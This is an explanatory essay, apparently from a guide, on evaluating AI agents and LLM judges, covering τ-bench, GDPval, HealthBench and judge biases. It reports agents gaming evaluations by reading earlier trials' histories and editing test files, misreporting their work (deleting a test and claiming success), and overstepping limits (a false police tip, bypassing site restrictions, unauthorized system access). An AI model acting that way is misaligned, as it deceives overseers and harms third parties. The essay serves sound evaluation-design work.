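Evaluators often combine these. A simulated customer, for instance, usually comes with a sandboxed database.

Failing to reset the environment between trials can inflate scores. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left by earlier trials. Sharing resources can also lower scores, since many trials may fail together if a machine runs out of memory, for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

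### Checking a database, step by step

The usual grader in a sandbox is a *state check*, which compares the environment's state after the run with the state it should be in. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to customer service tasks in retail and air travel.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If only one is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle. The grading works like this:

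1. A program loads a fresh copy of the shop's database, with 500 users and 1,000 orders.
2. A language model plays Davis, following an instruction that the agent can't see. The agent gets the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing the database.
3. They talk until the simulated customer ends the conversation.
4. The program compares the database with a goal database, in which the only change is the return of the bottle.
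5. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64".

The score is the product of the two results, each 0 or 1, so the agent has to pass both checks. It can ask questions in any order and look up whatever it likes without affecting the score, because neither changes the database. Comparing the whole database also catches side effects, so an agent that returned the bottle but cancelled somebody else's order would fail.

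This method requires each task to have exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and removed any ambiguity they found, such as a missing payment method. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and rechecked those with low success rates.

A state check can still pass an agent that broke the rules. The shop requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but the database ends up the same whether or not the agent asks for it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may not be sufficient for success. The text search can also accept a wrong amount, since "$154.04" contains "54.04".

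Evaluators can also check the steps the agent took. In its refund example, Anthropic requires a tool call that verifies the customer's identity, a step that might not show in the final state. But it warns against requiring a fixed sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that designers didn't anticipate. It therefore makes sense to require only the steps that are mandatory under the policy.

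### When there is a second good outcome

Claude Opus 4.5 failed the τ²-bench flight task because the loophole it found led to an outcome the task's author hadn't foreseen. To avoid such failures, Zhu and colleagues recommend that the goal include every state a successful agent could reach. Listing all those states in advance is hard, and trial runs help only if the agents in them are inventive enough. Yao and colleagues refined their tasks using trial runs with GPT-4 Turbo, and a stronger model may find outcomes that never came up in those runs.

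The airline might not have wanted Opus 4.5 to pass. Anthropic gives no details of the loophole, which the airline might see as good service or as an expensive gap in its policy. Some intended solutions also look much like loopholes. In one original τ-bench task, the policy forbids changing a basic economy flight, and the agent is supposed to suggest cancelling it and booking another.

When a strong model fails a task, someone should read the transcript and decide whether the outcome was acceptable. If it was, the evaluator can add it as a second goal state. If it wasn't, the evaluator should explicitly forbid it in the policy, because the agent has no access to unwritten rules.

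### Passing by doing nothing

In some tasks, the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged, such as when a customer asks to change a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to change. Zhu and colleagues found that such tasks make up 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that returns only empty responses passes all of them, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the roughly 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

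This also affects how to read other scores. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks may have passed all the impossible ones, which make up 38% of the total, by failing to act. It would then have passed only about a fifth of the tasks that required it to do something (12% of the total, out of 62%).

The impossible tasks are worth keeping, because an airline needs to know whether its agent will refuse them. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it shouldn't. The grader could require evidence that the agent understood the request, for example by checking that it looked up the ticket and gave the correct reason for refusing. Evaluators can also run a do-nothing agent and publish its score next to the other agents' scores.

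An agent can also pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by printing the entire database, because the check for those tasks searches the agent's reply for text from the database.

### Websites and whole computers

When an agent uses real software, the grader can check more things. WebArena gives agents tasks in a web browser. According to Anthropic, WebArena's grader checks the page's address and contents and, for tasks that change data, the site's underlying records. OSWorld gives the agent a whole computer. After the agent finishes, OSWorld's scripts inspect files, application settings, databases and items on the screen.

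These checks break when the software changes. Many of OSWorld's checks find information by its place in a web page's code, and by 2025 website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks are 28% of the Chrome tasks, so the estimate implies that the agent would have passed all 13 if the checks had worked.

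One recommendation is to freeze the environment when a benchmark comes out, instead of relying on websites that keep changing. But a frozen copy gets less realistic every year.

Errors in WebArena inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Its LLM judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A".

A live run also needs a grader that the agent can't tamper with. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, agents had write access to the test files, so they could score 100% without doing any of the work.

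### Simulated customers

A simulated customer can make a good agent fail a trial by misstating the request or leaving too early. In a check of its simulator, *τ²-Bench* (2025) therefore had two people review each conversation. The reviewers judged whether the simulated customer followed its instructions, used its tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. They separated critical errors, which made the task impossible for the agent, from harmless ones.

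τ²-bench also added 114 telecom tasks, in which the customer has tools too. As *MUA-RL* (2025) notes, this resembles technical support, where both sides have to act. The reviewers found far fewer simulator errors in these tasks than in the older ones, and none that were critical. *τ²-Bench* attributes the improvement to an environment that tightly limits what the simulated customer can do.

Those limits also make the simulated customer less realistic. Mei Davis's instruction describes someone who is in debt and sad, but brief. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that only three of twelve benchmarks with tool-using agents model emotional behavior, and τ-bench isn't one of them. An agent that does well with patient simulated customers may do worse with an angry one.

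Simulated customers are also useful when the output being graded is itself an agent, because it would be hard to learn how often the agent succeeds by reading its code. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has an AI developer build a customer-service agent from a company's records, existing code and a client it can question. It then runs that agent with simulated customers the developer hasn't seen. Across 53 tasks, the best developer, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, built agents that passed only 23.9% of the simulations.

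### How often the agent succeeds

An agent can pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next. Two measures summarize repeated trials. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. If each trial succeeds independently with probability $p$, *pass@k* is $1-(1-p)^k$ and *pass^k* is $p^k$.

An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of $1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$, but a pass^3 of $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$. With ten trials, pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is about 6%.

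The right measure depends on how people will use the system. A programmer may be happy with ten attempts if she can use tests to find one that works. An airline needs each refund handled correctly the first time, so pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is a better measure for it.

Evaluators don't know $p$ and have to estimate these figures from trials. If an agent passes a task in $c$ of $n$ trials, Yao and colleagues use

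$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \quad \text{for pass\textasciicircum k}, \qquad 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \quad \text{for pass@k}$$

and average the results over all tasks. The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials that contain only successes. With six successes in eight trials, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three do, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. Simply cubing six-eighths gives 42%, which is too high on average.

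The averaging matters because tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail trials, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% success rate, pass^8 would be only about 2%. So the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, which helps in deciding which tasks to give it.

However, high consistency doesn't always mean an agent is good. The do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks in a single trial, and its pass^8 is also 38% because it behaves identically every time, so repeating a trial doesn't correct a bad check. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of 100 trials, the task is most likely broken.

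### Outcomes that arrive late

A database check right after the conversation can show that the agent issued the refund, but not whether the money arrived or whether the customer had to call again the next week. If those are the criteria, the evaluator has to keep the run's records and grade it later.

Forecasting is the clearest example of a live test. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only questions about future events whose outcomes are unknown when the models answer, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. The forecasts are scored once the events resolve, but developers may replace a model before then.

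Statistical offices revise unemployment figures, so a question about next December's rate should specify whether the first published figure or a later one settles it. A large set of questions can also provide less evidence than it seems to. If a hundred of them depend on the same election, one surprise can decide most of them.

Comparing a model's forecasts with current prices on a prediction market, where people bet on events, is faster than waiting for the outcomes. But it measures agreement with the market, so it penalizes a model whose forecasts are more accurate than the market's.

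### What production traffic can and can't settle

Results from real use sometimes differ from test results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they studied had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, whereas one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

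The researchers then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's true objective shifted their success substantially, and telling them a false one shifted it substantially in the opposite direction. So agents' mistaken guesses about what a test is for may explain part of the gap. Real users may also bring easier cases, so the comparison depends on how well the production cases match the evaluations.

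Production data also needs a grader. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Counting satisfied users might miss this, because a user who believes the agent's closing message has no reason to complain. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, which published the study, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

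In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. Random assignment lets the company attribute a difference to the change, but Anthropic notes that a test can take days or weeks and reveals little about why one version did better. Detecting small differences also takes a lot of traffic. The airline would need about 6,000 conversations per version to detect an improvement from 80% to 82% of issues resolved, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

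An A/B test can still mislead if it uses the wrong measure. If one version of the agent ignores the $100 refund cap, its customers may well be happier and more likely to return. The test would measure their satisfaction correctly, but the airline would be wrong to conclude that this version was doing its job.

### Harm to people outside the test

An agent on the open internet can affect people who never agreed to take part. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case from July 18, 2026. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating it might have information about one of them.

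A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on October 7, nearly twelve weeks after the event, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). Claude had also submitted other forms it shouldn't have and reached data that websites had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access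 for its internal evaluations.

A state check might not have caught any of this. τ-bench can compare its whole database before and after a run, but an evaluator can't do the same for the internet. A grader that checked only whether the agent had completed and sent the form would have passed the false tip.

Evaluators can search transcripts for harm afterwards, but that takes a lot of work and can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during evaluations. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, among transcripts the scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first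 pass flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

Prevention is therefore much better than detection, and copies of websites on a closed network are safer than the live sites. Somebody still has to confirm that the network is closed. In all four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

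## Judging quality when there is no answer key

A state check can confirm that the airline's agent paid the refund, but not that its message to the customer was good. The evaluator has no stored answer to compare the message with and no test to run on it, and nothing in the database depends on it. Much professional work is similar, including legal memos, slide decks and medical advice. The standard for such work is the judgment of competent people, so an LLM judge is useful to the extent that it predicts that judgment.

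### Expert judgment

Researchers who collect expert judgments usually hide who produced the work and ask specific questions about it. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 clinical scenarios. Panels of physicians who didn't know where each answer came from rated the answers on a five-point scale in 11 areas, including accuracy, safety and communication.

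Expert time is expensive. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* puts the cost of assessing a single answer at $5 to $10 in recent studies, and longer work costs more.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations, and two who saw the same pair agreed about 71% of the time. A judge that agrees with experts 70% of the time may therefore do about as well as another expert.

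### Three forms of LLM judge

Suppose the airline wants to grade its agent's reply to a customer whose flight was cancelled. The simplest instruction for a judge asks for a single score:

```
Rate how well this reply handles the customer's complaint,
from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent).
```

Scoring a reply takes only one call to the judge, and the airline can track the average score from week to week. But a 7 has no fixed meaning. One judge may give every competent reply a 7 or an 8, which hides the differences between them, while another uses the whole scale. Describing each level in the prompt helps, but the score still doesn't show whether a reply lost points for a missing date or a rude sentence.

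A pairwise judge doesn't need a scale:

```
Here are two replies to the same customer, A and B.
Which one handles the complaint better? Answer A, B or tie.
```

The better of two replies may still be too bad to send. A win rate also counts every loss the same, whether the losing work was slightly weaker or dangerous. Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used the work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic".

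The third form takes a rubric and asks about one item at a time:

```
Criterion: the reply states when the refund will arrive.
Does the reply meet this criterion? Answer yes or no,
and quote the passage that settles it.
```

A program then adds up the verdicts, and the airline can see which requirement a reply missed. But the score doesn't reflect anything that isn't on the list. A reply can apologize, name the amount and give the date, and still sound as if the airline were doing the customer a favor.

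### How wins become a ranking

To publish a leaderboard, an evaluator has to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking. Counting wins isn't enough, because a model that mostly faced weak opponents would look strong. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each system $i$ a rating $R_i$ and assumes that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

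$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A program searches for the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

Suppose model A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons, and B beats C in 12 of 20. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, which corresponds to $400 \times \log_{10} 3 \approx 191$ points. B's odds against C are 1.5 to 1, or 70 points. That puts A 261 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, even though no judge has compared the two.

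The prediction assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If a judge prefers A to B for accuracy, B to C for layout and C to A for brevity, no set of ratings can reproduce all three verdicts, but the program will still produce a ranking.

A leaderboard can also update its Elo ratings after every comparison, but then the order of the comparisons affects the result. *Ranking Unraveled* lists inconsistent rankings among the problems of using Elo for language models. Fitting all the comparisons at once removes this dependence on order, and many leaderboards that call their ratings "Elo" now do this.

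### GDPval: comparison by professionals

GDPval is OpenAI's attempt to measure how well models do the work that professionals are paid for. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and people with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them based on their own work. One task for an audio technician is to draw a one-page stage plot for a touring band, showing each musician's microphones, amplifiers and monitors. A program could check that the page is landscape, but it could not easily determine whether a stage crew could set up from the drawing.

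Patwardhan and colleagues chose blind comparison by experts as their main measure because the tasks are hard to grade automatically. The outputs include spreadsheets, slides, audio and design files, and experts care about structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. A win rate also has no built-in ceiling, because once models regularly beat the professionals, evaluators can compare them with a stronger model instead.

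For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables, and wrote down their reasons. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's deliverables sometimes included its name.

Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI generated three deliverables per task from each model and had three people grade each one, for 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work, although an expert can save some time by ranking several models' deliverables together.

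The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the professional 47.6% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the experts' reasons still show that one verdict can combine judgments of several different qualities. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files for errors, mostly visible ones, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

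### OpenAI's automated grader

To make grading cheaper, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons as the experts. They coded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For a human verdict $H$ and an automated verdict $A$, agreement is the average of

$$1 - |H - A|$$

If an expert prefers the model's work and the automated grader scores the comparison as a tie, that counts as half an agreement. By this measure, the grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

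The five-point gap is larger than it sounds because a coin flip would score 50% on this formula. The experts score about 21 points above chance and the grader about 16, or roughly three quarters as much.

The averages also include weak models, for which agreement is easy. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose the professional would agree with them on most tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models. For the strongest OpenAI models, the automated grader performed worse relative to the human experts, possibly because models tend to favor outputs like their own. The grader is least reliable for the strong models that evaluators mostly want to compare.

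The grader also had access problems that better judgment wouldn't fix. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, some because the grader had no internet access, and three because they required running programming languages other than Python. The grader had trouble with sounds other than speech, and missing fonts could change how a document looked to it.

Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as experimental and don't consider it a full substitute for professionals, whose comparisons remain their recommended method.

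### GDPval-AA: model judges on the same tasks

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses the same 220 tasks in its GDPval-AA benchmark, but a language model, instead of the professionals, compares the work of two other models. The first version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a rotating panel to replace it.

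Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out how the current version, v2.1, works:

1. Each model gets a task, its reference files, a sandbox with web access and up to 250 turns to produce its files.
2. A program picks two models' submissions for the same task and labels them A and B at random.
3. It picks one judge from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge sees the documents both as text and as images. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini.
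4. The judge decides which submission responds better to the task.
5. After an initial round with varied opponents, the program mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because a result that anyone could have predicted adds little information.

The ratings come from Crowd-BT, a variant of Bradley–Terry that allows for judges that make mistakes. In its standard form, a judge reports the real preference with probability $\eta$ and the opposite with probability $1-\eta$. If one submission deserves to win 69% of the time and $\eta$ is 0.9, it will win about 65% of the verdicts. The correction helps with inconsistent judges, but it can't detect a preference that all the judges share, because the quality estimates come from the judges' past verdicts.

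On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, and the older Claude Opus 5 has 1730. The 136-point gap implies Opus 5.5 should win about 69% of comparisons between the two. The top three models are within ten points of each other, and each rating is uncertain by about 26 points either way, so their order could easily be different.

The absolute scores depend on the anchor. In June, Artificial Analysis had set human performance at 1000, and Claude Fable 5 led with 1818. Taken literally, the 818-point gap means the judges would prefer Fable 5's work to a professional's about 99 times in 100. That may be true of these judges, but comparisons between closely matched models give little direct evidence of a gap that wide, and only human graders could show whether professionals agree. Version 2.1 instead sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600,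 so its scores no longer imply a comparison with people.

OpenAI's 66% agreement figure doesn't apply directly to GDPval-AA. The judges there are newer, which probably helps, but they compare work from two models, often of similar strength, and agreement tends to be lower when the difference is small.

GDPval-AA carried the most weight in Artificial Analysis's overall index in June, but the company removed it in version 5.0. The index now includes AA-Briefcase, which uses a pass/fail rubric for requirements such as reaching the right conclusion, and pairwise comparison for what the company calls analytical quality and presentation.

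### HealthBench: a rubric for medical advice

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025, relies entirely on rubrics. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians across 60 countries developed its 48,562 criteria.

Each criterion carries points, which are negative for content that a reply should avoid. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of all the positive points. Suppose someone describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for advising them not to drive, 5 for asking about other symptoms and −8 for suggesting that they wait and see. A reply that tells them to call an ambulance and not to drive, but also suggests that they wait and see, gets $(10 + 5 - 8)/20$, or 35%.

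*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that negative items that penalize unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models on two newer medical benchmarks.

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether a reply meets a criterion. To test this judge, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations. The physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion.

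The measure of agreement was macro-F1. F1 for "met" verdicts combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians agree with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met" verdicts, so a judge can't score well by answering "met" every time. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707.

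In *MeditronFO* (2026), the physicians scored only 0.672 when compared with one another by the same method, so GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician slightly more than another physician did. That doesn't make it a better clinician, because individual physicians have quirks, and a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would beat most of them on this measure. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded average physician agreement in five of HealthBench's seven themes and ranked above the bottom third of physicians in all seven.

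The physicians' score of 0.672 also means that doctors can disagree even when the criterion is written down. For example, two doctors can read the same reply and differ on whether it conveys enough urgency. The judge looks much better where doctors agree. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians agreed closely on 197 items based on HealthBench, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' final judgments on 189 of the 197 items, or 95.9%.

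The original test covers only the consensus criteria, but most of the rubric consists of criteria that physicians wrote for one conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, which applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, these conversation-specific criteria made up 85% of those graded. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B as its judge, which scored 0.698 on the consensus criteria, nearly the same as GPT-4.1, but was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific ones. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under one judge and doesn't compare its scores with published ones.

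The 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work, and physicians again wrote a rubric for each. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports the length-adjusted score because length can influence automated grading.

### How reliably judges check a single item

HealthBench replies are short compared with what agents produce. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on longer material. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each consisting of an AI output, one criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. In 1,615 items, the output is a research report, with an average length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In the other 843, it is the complete record of a coding agent's work, with an average length of about 49,000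 tokens.

In one example, a coding agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asks it to paste a key, the agent declines and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge had to check that the agent didn't quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge passed the agent for protecting the key, which is good behavior but a different criterion.

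Two groups of people labeled every item separately. They agreed on 90.4% of the items, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The work took about 500 hours.

Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy. Random guessing and always answering "yes" both score 50% on this measure, even though always answering "yes" would be correct for about 83% of the coding items.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding agents |
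|---|---|---|
| Best of 18 model judges | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Researchers' internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |

On coding, the hired annotators, whom the researchers had selected by a trial and then trained, scored more than five points higher than GPT-5.4. This large difference doesn't show in the overall averages of the two human groups, 94.5 and 90.5, which make the best judges look equal to people. The comparison also slightly favors the people, because the final labels were based partly on theirs. Models released since the study may do better than the 18 it tested.

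No judge was best at grading both research reports and coding agents, and the top judges made different mistakes. On average, only 16% of the errors on research reports and 21% on coding overlapped among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as enough and sometimes added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was too strict with coding agents but too lenient with research reports, so an evaluator can't correct for a judge's strictness on one kind of work and reuse that correction on another.

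Peng and colleagues also tried some common ways to save money or improve accuracy, using six judges and a fifth of the items:

- Checking several criteria in one call made little difference for research reports. For coding agents, every judge got worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points.
- Taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same judge helped, especially for coding agents. More votes added little, since they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.
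- Telling the judge to be strict raised one small model's score on coding by 11.8 points and lowered the score of a stronger one, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2.

These figures apply to clean criteria. Before building the benchmark, the researchers removed about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information" with no date or source to check against. They also removed items that called for a subjective preference. RuVerBench therefore measures how well judges answer nearly factual questions about long texts. Such questions make up most of a good rubric, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well judges assess tone.

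### What a rubric can and can't make objective

A rubric replaces one large judgment with many smaller questions, some of them nearly factual. People can disagree about whether the airline's reply is good and still agree that it gives a date. Judges also do better with narrow questions. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians and a model sorted 1,285 exchanges between patients and an AI assistant into four classes and agreed on 93.1% of them. Agreement was far lower for GDPval, at 66%, although the material and the judges differed too.

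Someone still has to choose the questions and decide how many points each is worth. Suppose the airline's rubric gives 1 point for apologizing and 2 points for explaining when the money will arrive. One reply apologizes but gives no date, and another gives the date but doesn't apologize. The second wins by 2 to 1. If the airline swaps the weights, the first wins by 2 to 1, even though the graders all agree and their yes-or-no verdicts haven't changed.

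*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for having physicians write and weight its items without giving a transparent rationale for ranking one above another. *GAPS* instead generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines, so each item can be traced to published evidence. This still relies on judgment, because the panels that wrote the guidelines had to decide what mattered, and somebody had to choose which guidelines to use.

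A rubric can also omit something important, and asking people to compare whole outputs is a good way to find out what is missing. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a benchmark with 44 to 90 pass/fail criteria per task. When Harvey had legal experts choose between two thorough answers, invented facts were a main reason for rejecting one, but the benchmark's original headline score was only the share of criteria met. Artificial Analysis, which runs a version of the benchmark, has since added a separate check for false statements about the case documents. One model lists possible false statements, and a second tries to dismiss each of them. If even one serious false statement survives, the task scores zero.

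Some items are also narrower than they sound. The rubric judge in AA-Briefcase doesn't receive the outside sources a report cites, so its instructions are to check only that citations are present, specific and well-formed. A fabricated citation in the right format could pass. The instruction is reasonable given this limit, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that the citations are real.

The effect of a judge's errors also depends on how its verdicts are combined. If the score is the share of criteria met, a few wrong verdicts change it only slightly. Some benchmarks instead pass a task only if it meets every criterion. This is sensible when a single mistake would ruin the work, but it means one wrong rejection can fail a perfect deliverable. With 55 criteria, the median in the Harvey benchmark, a judge that wrongly rejects 1% of satisfied criteria would fail about 42% of perfect deliverables,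 if its errors are independent. Artificial Analysis also reports how many tasks would pass if one or two missed criteria were allowed, which helps show how often judge errors might be causing failures.

Even accurate verdicts on good criteria may not add up to an expert's overall opinion. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians approved of the model-written rubric items, and the automated judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.76 against physicians on single criteria. But its scores for whole cases correlated at only 0.54 with the physicians' own. Inconsistency in the physicians' scores may explain some of that gap. Adding up the criteria probably contributes too, since a doctor may dismiss an otherwise complete answer because of one bad recommendation, or forgive a missing detail that doesn't matter for the patient.

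An evaluator can check how much the weights matter by using the stored verdicts to rescore every output under several reasonable weightings, which requires no further calls to the judge. If the same model leads under all of them, the choice of weights hardly matters. Otherwise, the evaluator has to decide which weighting fits the airline's customers.

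## What can go wrong when a model grades a judgment call

Even with good criteria and sensible weights, scores can be wrong because the judge can misapply them. If a program compares refund amounts wrongly, somebody can find the mistake in the booking records, but no record shows whether a reply handles a complaint well, so a judge's consistent error can go unnoticed for months. Some of these errors come from features that should make no difference, such as which of two replies comes first in the prompt.

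### Order and length

An evaluator can easily detect position bias by running each comparison twice, with the two outputs in opposite order. If the judge picks the output listed first both times, its verdict doesn't show which is better.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article in the prompt. With some judges, moving the article from the end of the prompt to the beginning changed a preference for the second summary into a preference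 for the first.

Random inconsistency alone can't explain a reversal rate above 50%. If a judge picks a particular output with probability $p$ in either order, it picks different winners in the two orders with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found reversals in 55.4% of pairs across four older open-weight judges, and in 78.8% for Gemma 2, so these judges must often have chosen an output because of its position.

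Newer judges do much better in at least one test. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) counted how many verdicts changed after a swap, beyond those that change when a judge gets the same prompt again. The figure was at most 6 in 100 for five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

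Some recent judges are less stable. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of summaries in which order affected the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. The similarity of the outputs probably matters too. Zarei and colleagues, whose summaries had similar content and nearly the same length, suggest that a judge relies on position when little else separates two outputs. Successive versions of one model often produce outputs that similar.

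The usual remedy is to run both orders and treat a reversed verdict as a tie. This loses little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with JudgeBench's answer key. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap agreed with the key 60–69% of the time, while those that changed agreed only 47–51% of the time. But running both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and a stable verdict can still be wrong.

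Zarei and colleagues also let the judges answer "Equal" and had them reflect before deciding. Together these changes cut order-related disagreement by 44–65%. Two "Equal" verdicts count as agreement, so some of this improvement may come from judges answering "Equal" instead of picking a winner.

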